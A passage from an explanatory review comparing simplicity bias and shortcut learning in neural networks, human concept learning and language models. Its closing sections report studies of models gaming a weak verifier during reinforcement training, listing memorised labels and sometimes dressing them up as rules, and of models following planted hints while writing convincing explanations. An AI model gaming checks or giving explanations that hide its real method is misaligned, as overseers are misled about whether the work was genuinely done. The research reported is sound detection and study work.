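When paired puzzles alone were used to weaken the statistical features, the networks barely improved on label-priority puzzles and lost most of their accuracy on rule-priority ones. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network relying on such features may have nothing else to learn from when they disappear. Similarly, when the shortcut was removed from a parity task, Chou and Hoang's two-layer networks could not learn the intended rule.

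Paired puzzles did improve the results once the networks also had written steps to learn from. The gain on label-priority puzzles averaged about 8 percentage points over three repeats, although it varied considerably. The researchers got nearly the same gain when they halved the original data to keep the total number of training puzzles equal, so the extra puzzles alone don't explain it. More layers also helped only with the written steps. Without the steps, networks with 16 or 32 layers did worse than those with eight.

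These results limit the earlier pessimism but don't refute it. Networks trained only on labels still failed when the generator changed, as BERT had. But Zhang and colleagues had argued that learning to reason is difficult because nobody can remove every statistical feature from the data, and Vompa and Tammet's networks succeeded even though some of these features remained. For instance, the number of times the query appeared as a conclusion still correlated with the label at 0.131, down from 0.486.

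In Vompa and Tammet's rule-priority data, the number of rules that led to the query predicted the label better than the total number of rules. The two numbers are related, so balancing the total in the original experiment probably changed both. BERT may therefore have been relying on the number of rules that led to the query, or on some other related feature, instead of the total.

The networks' success also depended on special labels, absent from ordinary text, that marked each word as a fact, a condition, a conclusion or the query. They were less reliable on puzzles of depth 7 to 12, which were deeper than any in training. On these deeper puzzles, in the label-priority set, direct answers were 76.2% accurate with 48 layers and 93.2% accurate with 128. The 128-layer network reached 98.3% when it wrote out its steps.

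### What the successful networks seem to do

Vompa and Tammet looked for signs of forward chaining by estimating what answer the network would give after each layer. On puzzles whose rules had three conditions, the correct answer usually emerged only after about as many layers as the puzzle's depth, as one would expect if each layer carried out one round of forward chaining.

On puzzles whose rules had only one condition, the answer could emerge much sooner. A network can solve these by combining rules in parallel. Given A → B, B → C, C → D and D → E, one layer can produce A → C and C → E, and the next can combine those into A → E. This takes two layers instead of the four that forward chaining would need. The method is logically valid, so it isn't a shortcut in the sense used here. The researchers think the networks may use both methods together. With several conditions per rule, the number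 of possible combinations can grow exponentially, which may explain why the networks seem to chain those rules one round at a time.

Vompa and Tammet cite earlier research on simplicity bias to explain the shortcuts but, like Zhang and colleagues, don't test whether the bias causes them. One of their comparisons suggests that a bias towards short descriptions could favour correct reasoning. Replacing the network's eight different layers with a single layer applied eight times raised accuracy on label-priority puzzles from 89.1% to 95.9%, though only in networks with the usual feed-forward units after each attention step.

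A repeated layer has a shorter description than eight separate ones, and forward chaining repeats one step many times. An architecture that makes repetition easy may therefore make the intended rule simpler for the network. The comparison doesn't show that this is the reason, because sharing weights also changes how the network trains.

### Learning a missing rule

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tested transformers on a task in which the obvious way to generalise leads to the wrong answer. The task used a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1 and change together according to a fixed rule. In the main experiment, a cell became 1 if it and its two neighbours contained an odd number of 1s. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray hid the result for one of them by ignoring the network's errors wherever that pattern occurred.

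Flipping any of the three bits changes the answer, so the three patterns most similar to the hidden one all have the opposite answer. Predicting the hidden answer from similar patterns therefore fails. Gray proves that several standard similarity-based methods must get the hidden pattern wrong.

A preference for low degree would fail too. If the bits are −1 and +1, the rule is the product of all three, up to a change of sign. Let y be the correct output for the hidden pattern and v the network's output for it. If the network fits the seven visible patterns exactly, its coefficient on the three-bit product is (7 + vy)/8, again up to sign. The network can make this coefficient zero by outputting v = −7y, which has the wrong sign for the hidden pattern.

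The networks could still learn the hidden result indirectly. Gray trained them to predict four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next step. A wrong prediction for the hidden pattern then caused mistakes in later steps, where errors did count. After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 two-layer networks had learned the hidden result. On patterns that networks had failed to learn at first, 47 of 60 succeeded after 220 passes.

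Accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near 0% until accuracy on the visible patterns exceeded about 85%, then rose sharply. Random guessing would have given about 50%, so the networks first learned the opposite of the correct answer, as both similarity and low degree would predict. They corrected this error only when their other predictions were accurate enough for the later mistakes to be informative.

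The title of the paper is therefore slightly misleading. The training data never included the hidden result directly, but still determined it. Gray confirmed that the hidden result can be worked out from two consecutive steps but not from one. In a related experiment with a more complicated rule, networks that predicted only one step never recovered the hidden results. In the parity example above, by contrast, several functions fit the training data equally well, and only the network's bias determines which one it learns.

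Gray presents the result as proof that transformers can, in principle, do more than copy the answers of similar examples. The result doesn't show how often they do so in practice, and Gray makes no such claim about large language models.

A second task gave less complete results. Networks had to identify two operations on whole numbers from their inputs and outputs, then apply them to a new number. They had seen each operation in training but never that pair. For the four pairs Gray studied most closely, accuracy ranged from 28% to 73% when training included the intermediate steps, and from 6% to 33% when it didn't.

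## How does human parsimony differ from the network's bias?

People and networks may both prefer simple rules but rank the candidate rules differently. Psychologists measured the human preference long before anyone studied simplicity bias in ReLU networks, and many of their experiments used categories small enough to give to a network too.

### Six categories with the same entropy

In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had people learn categories of objects with three yes-or-no features, such as size, colour and shape. Three such features make eight possible objects, and each category contained four of them. These categories fall into six types, if we ignore which feature is which and which of its values counts as "yes". *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) lists the six types and their order of difficulty for people.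 In the table, "length" is the number of times features appear in the shortest formula for the category written with "and", "or" and "not".

| Type | Objects in the category | Length | Average sensitivity | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Bit 1 is 0 | 1 | 1 | Easiest |
| II | Bits 1 and 2 are equal | 4 | 2 | Second easiest |
| III | Bits 1 and 3 are 0, or bit 2 is 0 and bit 3 is 1 | 4 | 1.5 | Harder |
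| IV | At least two bits are 0 | 5 | 1.5 | Same as III |
| V | Bit 1 is 0, with the answer reversed when bits 2 and 3 are both 1 | 6 | 2 | Same as III |
| VI | The number of 1s is even | 10 | 3 | Hardest |

All six types have entropy 1, so a preference for low entropy can't explain why some are easier. Low sensitivity correctly predicts the easiest and hardest types, but it ranks types III and IV as easier than type II, whereas people find type II easier. Type II may be easier because a learner can ignore the third feature. Formula length fits better, though it gives types II and III the same score and separates three types that people find equally hard.

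The fit also depends on which connectives the formulas can use. With "exclusive or", the formula for type VI needs only three mentions of a feature, while the one for type III still needs four. Yet people find type VI the hardest, so they don't seem to readily apply the idea of odd and even numbers to a mixture of sizes, colours and shapes.

### From difficulty to choice

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, extended this work to a much wider range of categories, with three or four features and two to four members. As Chater (2000) describes in *The logic of human learning*, participants saw pictures of "amoebas" that differed in features such as nucleus size and shape, and had to learn which ones belonged to a particular species. People found a species harder to learn as the length of its shortest formula increased. *Bridging Psychology and Mathematics*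 illustrates the idea with "all the circles", which mentions one feature, and "small circles and yellow big objects", which mentions four.

*The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* suggests that people infer the simplest category consistent with the examples they see. How hard a category is to learn is only indirect evidence for this. *A logical framework to study concept-learning biases* points out that most experiments measuring this difficulty use categories with a single shortest rule. They test how hard that rule is to learn, whereas a shortcut arises when a learner has to choose between several rules that fit the examples.

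Some evidence suggests that the relevant length depends on the concepts a person has. In *The language of geometry*, a study of people's memory for sequences of positions, the length of the shortest expression that generates a sequence was an excellent predictor of educated adults' errors. For children and for the Munduruku, an Indigenous people of the Amazon, the same approach worked with a smaller set of basic instructions. A sequence that one person can describe briefly may therefore require a longer description from another. This evidence comes from how well each set of instructions fits people's errors, so it doesn't directly show which concepts they use.

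### Choosing between two explanations

Piasini and colleagues tested choice more directly. In each trial, participants saw two shapes and ten dots scattered around a hidden point, and had to decide which shape contained the point. The instructions compared the dots to seeds from a flower in one of two flower beds.

An ideal observer would consider every possible position of the hidden point within each shape. Suppose a single dot is equally far from a point and from the middle of a straight line, and the line is ten times as long as the typical scatter. Most positions on the line are too far away to explain the dot. Averaged over the whole line, the probability of the dot is about √(2π)/10, or a quarter, of its probability under the point. The ideal observer therefore favours the point by about four to one.

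Piasini and colleagues split this penalty for flexibility into four components. They assigned 202 people to four groups, each with a pair of shapes that mainly tested one component. They then measured people's sensitivity to each component, or how strongly it affected their choices compared with distance. A sensitivity of 0 means only distance mattered, and the ideal value is 1. Another 201 people saw the same kinds of display but had to pick the shape closest to the centre of the dots, which makes flexibility irrelevant.

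| Component | What counts against a shape | Sensitivity when finding the source | Sensitivity when finding the closest shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | More adjustable parameters, as with a line compared with a point | 4.66 ± 0.96 | 2.29 ± 0.41 |
| Boundary | A best-fitting position at the edge of the shape | 1.12 ± 0.10 | 0.89 ± 0.10 |
| Volume | More distinguishable positions, as on a longer line | 0.23 ± 0.12 | 0.19 ± 0.08 |
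| Robustness | Unfavourable curvature near the best-fitting position | 2.21 ± 0.12 | 2.27 ± 0.15 |

People favoured the less flexible shape even when the instructions gave them no reason to. They are unlikely to have learned this preference during the experiment, because they received feedback only after every 100 trials and the ideal preference would have added only about five correct answers per session. The preference could also be too strong. In the dimensionality group, people whose sensitivity was further from the ideal tended to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.69.

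Piasini and colleagues trained 50 neural networks on each version of the task. Each network combined a pretrained image model with further layers that included ReLU units. The networks trained to find the source developed sensitivities close to the ideal values, while those trained to find the closest shape had sensitivities near 0 for all four components. They conclude that networks show these preferences only when trained to do so, whereas people show them regardless.

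This is good evidence that the networks adapted more fully to the task, but little evidence about their inbuilt simplicity bias. Each network trained extensively on the correct answers for its version of the task, while people had only instructions and brief practice. The two biases also apply to different things. Piasini and colleagues measured the flexibility of an explanation for the dots, whereas a network's simplicity bias concerns the function that maps the whole display to an answer. Always choosing the closest shape may well be the simpler function.

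A reviewer for the journal *eLife* noted that the study used only four pairs of shapes. Piasini and colleagues replied that two of the penalties varied from trial to trial, but agreed that a wider range of shapes would be useful. Another reviewer suggested that people might respond less to penalties that are hard to compute, such as volume. The researchers answered that volume is fairly easy to compute here, since it depends only on the length of a line. People's low sensitivity to volume therefore has no clear explanation.

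### Simple rules come first for both

People and networks start out similarly when they learn the same categories. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 87 people sort pictures of bees that differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs. A rule based on one feature did better than chance but couldn't classify every bee correctly. They also trained networks with one hidden layer of 20 ReLU units on the same categories.

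People and networks both learned the bees that fitted the one-feature rules faster than the other bees. The researchers also estimated which function each person was using on each trial and calculated its sensitivity. Sensitivity rose during learning in both people and networks, so both moved from simpler to more complex functions.

The early rule still influenced people after they learned a more accurate one. In one version of the task, any of the three features could serve as the first rule. Among the 20 people who mastered this version, those who had relied more on a feature during learning also relied on it more when they later classified bees with one feature hidden. This resembles how an early, simple solution can shape a network's final one, but the researchers reported this test only for people.

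*Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Carcassi and Szymanik, 2022) compares networks with a theory of human learning instead of human data. According to the language of thought hypothesis, people think by combining symbols, so a category should take longer to learn if its shortest formula is longer. The researchers trained ReLU networks on all 65,536 categories that four yes-or-no features can define, using 25 networks per category. They measured learning effort by average loss during training and compared it with formula length in 358 possible languages, each with a different set of connectives.

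Longer formulas went with greater effort in every language, with rank correlations from 0.22 to 0.77. The correlation was much lower in languages with a connective for "exclusive or" or its opposite, because these connectives give short formulas to categories that are hard for networks. Similarly, the order of difficulty of Shepard's types for people fits formula length poorly when "exclusive or" is a basic connective.

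Part of the correlation could come from entropy. Categories with very few or very many members tend to have short formulas, and a network that always gives the same answer classifies most of their objects correctly. Carcassi and Szymanik didn't separate this effect from formula length. Shepard's six types avoid this problem because they all have the same entropy.

### Learning the exceptions

In a larger study, *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how the early rule can interfere with learning. They used Shepard's type V task, in which a single feature correctly classified six of eight cartoon bugs and the other two were exceptions. They trained 207 people on 240 trials each, and for each person they trained a network with 32 ReLU units on the same sequence.

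One group saw rule-following bugs and exceptions in random order, another saw more exceptions as training went on, and a third saw fewer. Everyone saw each bug equally often overall. The table shows which strategy best described people and networks in the final test. Those not counted in the table followed other rules or answered at random.

| Exceptions during training | People: rule and exceptions | People: rule only | Networks: rule and exceptions | Networks: rule only |
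|---|---|---|---|---|
| Became more common | 65% | 22% | 51% | 19% |
| Stayed equally common | 44% | 30% | 41% | 40% |
| Became less common | 19% | 57% | 29% | 58% |

When the order was random, people classified only 44% of the exceptions correctly in the first block of trials, which is below chance, because they were applying the one-feature rule to bugs it misclassified. All 63 networks in this condition also dropped below chance on the exceptions. Many people still used only the rule at the end, even though it gave the wrong answer for a quarter of the bugs and they had received feedback on every trial.

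The networks resembled people partly because the researchers chose their learning rate, the amount of random noise in their hidden units and a 30% lapse rate to match people's average accuracy. They still differed in one respect: gradually adding exceptions helped people with both kinds of bug, but it made the networks slightly worse at the rule-following ones. This drop in accuracy disappeared when the researchers added a final block with the usual mixture, so it seems the networks forgot what they hadn't been trained on recently.

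In a second experiment with 1,027 people, some first learned a rule about one feature, and others first learned an "exclusive or" of two features. Gradually adding exceptions raised the share of people who learned the full type V category from 42% to 79% after one-feature training, and from 51% to 73% after "exclusive or" training. Networks showed the same pattern with nearly all the settings from the first experiment. Adding exceptions gradually raised their accuracy on those bugs by 5.1 percentage points after one-feature training and by 1.8 after "exclusive or" training.

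In the networks, training on one feature had reduced the hidden layer's activity to little more than one dimension, which made the other features harder to recover. When the researchers froze the hidden layer, the type of earlier training no longer made a difference. In people, the researchers could only infer something similar from reaction times. Still, the experiment shows that both people's and networks' preferences for simplicity depend on earlier learning.

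### Features that people overlook

People and networks differ much more on images. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) made pictures from small coloured patches arranged in five segments. Each picture belonged to one of five categories, which participants could identify from the overall shape or from a second feature. Depending on the experiment, the second feature was the colour and location of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average patch size, or the colour of the whole figure. The researchers compared 25 people in each experiment with ResNet50, a convolutional network pretrained on photographs.

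When shape and a second feature both predicted every label, people relied on shape in the first three experiments. Their accuracy on test pictures with only the second feature was between 20% and 24%, while guessing would give 20%. In the fourth experiment, where the second feature was the colour of the whole figure, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. The network relied more on the second feature than on shape in all four experiments.

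The researchers then removed the shape from 20% of the training pictures, so that only the second feature was always reliable. The network came to rely almost entirely on that feature. In the first three experiments, people still used shape and remained at chance on the other feature. Even when the colour of the whole figure was the better guide, 7 of 25 people still relied on shape.

Competition from shape doesn't fully explain this. In another experiment no shape predicted the category, and people's accuracy depended heavily on the only feature that did:

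| Predictive feature | People's accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7% |
| Average patch size | 52.4% |
| Colour of one segment | 21.5% |
| Colour and place of one patch | 17.5% |

The network learned all four features. In a separate test, people could see the small patches well enough to point out their positions. But they still performed at chance on the last two features when they were told which feature to use, shown the pictures for three seconds instead of one, or offered more money, although each of these groups had only ten people.

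Formula length doesn't predict these results. "One segment is red" is a shorter rule than a description of how five segments fit together, yet people learned the arrangement and not the colour. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that memory limits prevent people from learning the colour rule, because a learner who doesn't know which segment matters has to remember five colours and compare them across trials. They didn't measure memory, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is correct, people, like networks, can favour a feature because it is easier for them to extract.

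### Predictive features and easy features

These results seem to conflict with those of Shah and colleagues, whose networks relied on a simple feature even when more complex ones predicted the label better. Here, the network switched to the more predictive feature, but that feature was probably also easier for the network, which had already preferred it when both were equally predictive. Scimeca and colleagues likewise found that learning colour took a far smaller network than learning shape, and *Teaching deep networks to see shape* reports a preference for colour and texture even on very simple images.

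How much the features differ in reliability could matter too. Shah and colleagues' simple feature was nearly as reliable as the complex ones, whereas shape was missing from a fifth of Malhotra and colleagues' training pictures, so using another feature could improve the network's accuracy more. The two studies also used very different networks and data.

Malhotra and colleagues never made shape the more reliable feature. An experiment in which shape was always right and colour was right 80% of the time would help to separate the influence of ease from that of reliability. If a network continued to use colour, ease would be outweighing reliability.

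The researchers tried to bias the network toward shape by pretraining it on images that encourage this. It then used shape more, but still switched to the other feature when that became more predictive. This happened even when they froze 49 of the network's 50 layers and trained only the last. The frozen layers evidently still carried information about colour and size, which the last layer could learn to use. People's preference for shape was much harder to override.

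### What each preference measures

People measure a rule's length in concepts they already have. Their knowledge of the world and of the task's purpose can also make a longer rule more plausible than a shorter one. A network's bias toward a function depends on how much of its weight space produces that function and how easily training can extract the necessary features from the input.

Some parts of this contrast have better support than others. Experiments have measured how formula length affects people, but mainly for small categories with clearly separate features. The role of a person's existing concepts is less certain, because researchers infer those concepts from the formulas that best fit people's behaviour. For networks, Mingard and colleagues could estimate the prior over complete functions only for seven-bit networks. The evidence that ease of extraction matters comes from changes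 that can also affect other properties.

Malhotra and colleagues cite studies in which very young children developed a preference for shape after intensive teaching of new categories, so experience can create such a preference. World knowledge from a lifetime of recognising objects by shape might also explain how the adults in their own experiments behaved, but this is a conjecture.

These experiments give the least support to the role of purpose. Piasini and colleagues changed the purpose of the task, but people's preferences stayed much the same. Malhotra and colleagues told people which feature to use, but people still didn't learn the two hardest features. Neither study used labels with a familiar meaning, so they don't show how much it helps a person to know, for example, that the label names the bird and not the background.

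Human parsimony often favours the shortcut too. In the earlier seven-bit example, "copy bit 1" has a shorter formula than the parity rule, and people tend to try one-feature rules first, so a person who knew nothing else about the task would probably copy bit 1 as well. When a network classifies birds by their backgrounds and people don't, the difference may come less from their senses of simplicity than from people knowing what the word "bird" means.

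### Giving a network a preference for short rules

If part of the difference comes from what each learner already knows, it should be possible to make a network more human-like by changing its starting point. Marinescu and colleagues tried this with a model of human learning from Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008). The model generates rules at random from a small grammar in which every extra condition makes a rule less likely, so it has an explicit prior that favours short formulas.

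Marinescu and colleagues drew 10,000 concepts from this prior and used them for meta-learning, which trains a network to learn new tasks quickly. The procedure searches for starting weights that let the network predict well after a few small adjustments based on at most 20 examples of a concept. The architecture stays the same, but the starting weights are no longer random.

In one test, the network learned from nine of 16 objects, each with four features, and then classified all 16. Its answers accounted for 95% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 98% for the original model. An identical network with random starting weights gave every object the same probability, 0.52, of belonging to the first category. This second network had hardly begun to learn, so the comparison shows how much the first network's starting weights speed up learning, but not how an ordinary network would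 classify the objects after longer training.

The network also largely reproduced the human order of difficulty for Shepard's six types, except when its training included many mislabelled examples, which made type II harder than type III. For a pair of categories from a 1981 experiment, the one that a single weighted sum could separate was harder to learn for both people and the network. A bias towards features that a weighted sum can detect would be expected to make that category easier.

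The network imitated the original model poorly on a rule that was rare in the training concepts. Objects belonged to the first category if their third and fourth features were equal, which takes four conditions to state in the original model's grammar. The original model accounted for 95% of the variation in people's final answers, but the network accounted for only 56%. Marinescu and colleagues think the network was trained on too few rules of this kind to learn how the original model would generalise from them.

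The network had learned the eight training objects almost perfectly, but on each of the eight new objects it leaned towards the opposite category from most people. People's answers followed the rule about the third and fourth features. The network leaned towards the first category when the first two features were both 1 and away from it when both were 0. Each of the first two features alone gives the right answer for six of the eight training objects.

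## Does the explanation hold for current language models?

The network that Marinescu and colleagues built started from weights that favoured short rules. A language model also meets a new rule with weights that are far from random, because it has already learned to predict a vast amount of human text. That is one of five differences between current language models and the networks in the theorems:

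| Difference | Likely effect on the simplicity bias | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth or gated activation functions | Smooth ones keep it; gating may weaken it | Untrained networks with different components |
| Attention | Keeps a preference for low sensitivity | Theory and measurements of trained transformers |
| Pretraining on human text | Replaces the random starting weights, and with them the prior | Comparisons with people on the same rules |
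| Rules inferred from the prompt | Replaces a choice among weights with the behaviour of one fixed network | Accuracy on rules of different lengths |
| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | Can override the bias with whatever earns the reward | Two training runs with different checkers |

The activation function probably matters least, because in Teney and colleagues' experiments, untrained networks with smooth relatives of ReLU were almost as simple as those with ReLU. Gated units made random networks more complex, while residual connections kept them simple, and many newer models, including Alibaba's Qwen family, use both. The untrained GPT-2 had no gates, so its fairly repetitive text doesn't show which effect is stronger when a model has both.

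The low-entropy theorems don't cover attention, but trained transformers still tend to learn functions with low sensitivity. Transformers also have a limit that has little to do with entropy or sensitivity. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't always follow a long chain of links if it must answer immediately. The proof assumes limited numerical precision and a widely believed conjecture about what shallow circuits can compute. A model that writes out its steps avoids the limit, because each new token gives it another pass through its layers. The easiest solution for a model can therefore depend on whether it is allowed to write out steps before answering.

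### Learning a rule from the prompt

A language model can learn a rule from a few labelled examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. The prior P(f) describes the functions that random weights produce, so it doesn't directly apply here. The model's weights are already fixed and define a single function from prompts to answers, so any preference among rules must be part of that function.

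*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) looked for such a preference with an invented word, "bnik". Each example gave a total number of objects, the number one person had, and whether this counted as "bnik". After ten positive and ten negative examples, the model judged a new case. The researchers measured a concept's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest formula. "Fewer than 5" needs one operator, and "more than 5 and fewer than 10" needs three. They discarded any concept that was nearly identical to a simpler one, since a model could score well on it by learning the simpler one.

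In all four models tested, accuracy fell as the formulas got longer. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 83% on concepts with one operator to 66% on those with five, and Qwen2 72B dropped from 90% to 74%. The correlations between complexity and average accuracy were strong, from −0.85 to −0.96, but the reported p-values imply that each was calculated from only five averages. The correlation for Qwen2 72B fell just short of statistical significance.

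Low entropy can't explain the decline, because the examples and test questions were evenly balanced, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50% at every level. Smoothness might explain it. "Fewer than 5" has one boundary between yes and no, while "between 5 and 10" has two. A learner that copied the answer of the most similar example would make most of its mistakes near a boundary, so it would do worse on the second concept even with no preference for short formulas.

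Wang and colleagues describe the bias as similar to the human one, but they compared the models with the general finding from earlier research, not with people learning the same concepts. Like much of that research, their experiment measures how hard a rule is to learn, not which rule a learner would choose when several fit the examples.

### Language models and people on the same rules

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) directly compares language models with people. It uses 112 rules from a 2016 experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues, in which people had to work out which objects an invented word such as "wudsy" described. The objects varied in size, colour and shape. Thirty-four of the rules depended only on an object's own features, as in "circle or blue". The other 78 also required comparing the object with others, as in "the only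 blue object in the set".

People saw 25 sets of one to five objects and learned the correct answers after each set. The language models received the same objects as text, along with the correct answers for the earlier sets. The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when the learners had seen most of the evidence:

| Learner | Rules about an object's own features | Rules that compare objects |
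|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.3% | 75.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |

Learners can reach similar accuracy with different rules. When the researchers also asked GPT-4 to state its rule, its labels agreed with that rule about 96% of the time. But when the rule to be learned concerned an object's own features, GPT-4's final rule fitted every example in only 44.1% of cases. The figure was 82.4% for a Bayesian model of human learning, which builds rules from logical concepts and favours short ones.

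GPT-4's rules also tended to be long. For "circle or blue", it gave a rule equivalent to "blue, or a yellow or green circle", which picks out the same objects with more conditions. It found none of the three "exclusive or" rules. For "the only blue object", it gave a rule that picked out small blue rectangles and triangles and matched 82% of the labels. None of its final rules compared one object with another.

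Loo and colleagues raise the possibility that people do something similar, adding conditions to a rule as new examples arrive instead of searching for the shortest formula. That would weaken the usual account of human parsimony. Accuracy can't show which of these people do, because a long rule and a short one can give the same answers. Piantadosi and colleagues also didn't report the rules their participants described.

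The researchers also compared the mistakes that people and models made while learning. They adjusted about 2% of Gemma 7B's weights so that its answers matched the proportion of people who called each object "wudsy". On new lists of objects, the tuned model accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers and fitted them significantly better than the Bayesian model did. A version tuned on the correct labels was more accurate but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation, and the original model accounted for even less.

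So pretraining on human text doesn't seem to give a model human preferences by itself, but it may enable the model to acquire them with a little more training. The tuned model did almost as well on 20 rules left out of the tuning, though those rules shared parts with the ones used in tuning. It behaved almost exactly like the original model on rules about which shape had the majority or minority colour.

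None of these comparisons includes the same network with random starting weights, so it is hard to tell how much of the human-like behaviour comes from pretraining and how much from the tuning data. Marinescu and colleagues chose their training concepts to instil a preference for short rules, whereas ordinary text provides much less direct training in logic.

### Shortcuts that pass the checker

Many current models are trained further using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. If the program accepts answers that its designers would reject, training makes those answers more likely too.

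Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied this with 1,000 puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and states which trains go east. The model must find a short general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple checker checks whether the rule gives the correct labels for these trains, so it also accepts an answer like "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east", which only repeats labels from the prompt.

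To catch such answers, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars but kept their colours and other properties the same. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check but failed the one with new names. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5 models and two versions of OLMo, an open model. "Effort" is the amount of reasoning a model may do before it answers.

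| Model | Hard puzzles solved with a general rule | Shortcuts in 500 basic and easy puzzles | In 250 medium puzzles | In 250 hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3 | 3 | 7 |
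| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More than 90% of the shortcuts came from the medium and hard puzzles, and GPT-5 nano produced almost three quarters of the total. It used a shortcut on 74% of the hard puzzles, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini used more shortcuts, but it also properly solved 44% of the hard puzzles, up from 8%.

Some shortcuts were plain lists, while others were written as rules, such as "a train goes east if it has this car, or this car, or this car", with each car named. Helff and colleagues see the rule form as a sign of pressure to hide the shortcut. It might equally result from the instruction to answer with a logical rule, since a list of named cars can be written as one.

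GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models produced no shortcuts, which the researchers attribute to the absence of RLVR. That is plausible but not certain. The researchers had to presume which GPT models had used RLVR, because OpenAI hasn't published enough about its training to confirm it. Between 39% and 53% of the Ministral models' answers weren't valid rules, so those models had fewer chances to pass by any method. RLVR also doesn't always lead to shortcuts. OLMo-3 32B had undergone it and produced none, while OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, produced 13.

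### What the reward chooses and what the architecture prefers

A controlled experiment gives much stronger evidence about the cause. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model twice on the train puzzles, changing only the checker. With the simple checker, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By step 500, the model's score, out of a maximum of 10, was about 3.5 points higher on the simple check than on the renamed puzzles. With the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. The architecture and starting weights were identical, so neither can explain the difference.

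This kind of shortcut differs from the one in the seven-bit example, where the shortcut and the intended rule fit the training data equally well, so only the network's bias could determine which one it learned. On a hard train puzzle, the model often can't find a general rule. A list of names then earns a reward that an honest attempt would not, so training can strengthen the use of lists even if the model has no prior preference for them. Shortcuts were very rare on the easier puzzles, where a general rule usually earned the same reward, except in GPT-5 nano.

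A preference for short rules would work against these shortcuts, because a list of ten trains is longer than "it has a red car". The instructions also asked for a minimal rule. But "repeat the labels from the prompt" is a short procedure, and it passes the simple checker on every puzzle. The shortcut therefore counts as simple only if we measure the method that produced the answer rather than the rule in the answer. The experiment measures neither, so it is not evidence for or against a bias toward simple methods.

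The two causes can also work together. The checker determines which methods earn a reward, while the model's architecture and earlier training influence which of those methods it finds first. This experiment changed the checker, which isolates only the checker's effect.

### Signs of a shortcut in the reasoning

A model can also follow a shortcut and then write a convincing explanation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, a different group from the one behind SimpleLogic, tried to detect this from the moment at which a model settles on its answer. They planted three kinds of shortcut in small Qwen models:

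- **An open hint.** The prompt said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular value.
- **A hidden hint.** During training, the number of each maths question was also its answer.
- **A biased checker.** In maths, it accepted any answer divisible by 5, as well as the correct one.

The researchers counted a response as a shortcut if its answer passed only because of the hint or the biased checker. They tested for reliance on a hint by running the model again without it, and for reliance on the biased checker by regrading the same answer with an accurate checker.

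They then interrupted each explanation at several points to measure how settled the model's answer already was, using its uncertainty about the answer (the entropy of a prediction, not H(f)). This uncertainty was often low from the start in shortcut responses, whereas in the others it tended to fall gradually as the reasoning progressed.

On maths questions with a hidden hint, this method reached an F1 score of 0.90 for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) GPT-4o, which was given only the written explanation, scored 0.62. The advantage was smaller for open hints, at 0.73 against GPT-4o's 0.64, and almost vanished for open hints on programming questions, where both scored about 0.63.

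The experiments show that a plausible explanation is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. They don't measure how often models take shortcuts in ordinary use, because the researchers created the shortcuts themselves. A model may also be confident early because a question is easy, not because it took a shortcut, so the researchers deliberately chose difficult maths questions.

### How rewarding only the answer can produce reasoning

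Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that rewarding only the final answer can teach a transformer to work step by step rather than take a shortcut, provided that the training data include enough easy cases. In their task, the prompt lists the links of two separate chains, each with n points, and names a starting point. The model must find the end of the chain that contains that point. The reward is 1 for the correct end and 0 for the other, no matter what the model writes before answering.

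A model can earn a high reward by following the links directly. It can also wander back and forth along the correct chain for a very long time before it reaches the end, since the reward ignores the number of steps. The theorem shows that training leads to the direct method. If a share c of the training puzzles start within some fixed distance of the end, each step goes forward with a probability of at least 1 − ε after a training time of order

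n² / (cε²).

The model then solves puzzles of any length up to n. But if every training puzzle starts further away than a fixed fraction of n, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

A simplified case shows why easy puzzles matter so much. Suppose a model follows the correct link 90% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random place, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. From two steps away, it succeeds with a probability of

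0.9² + ½(1 − 0.9²) = 0.905.

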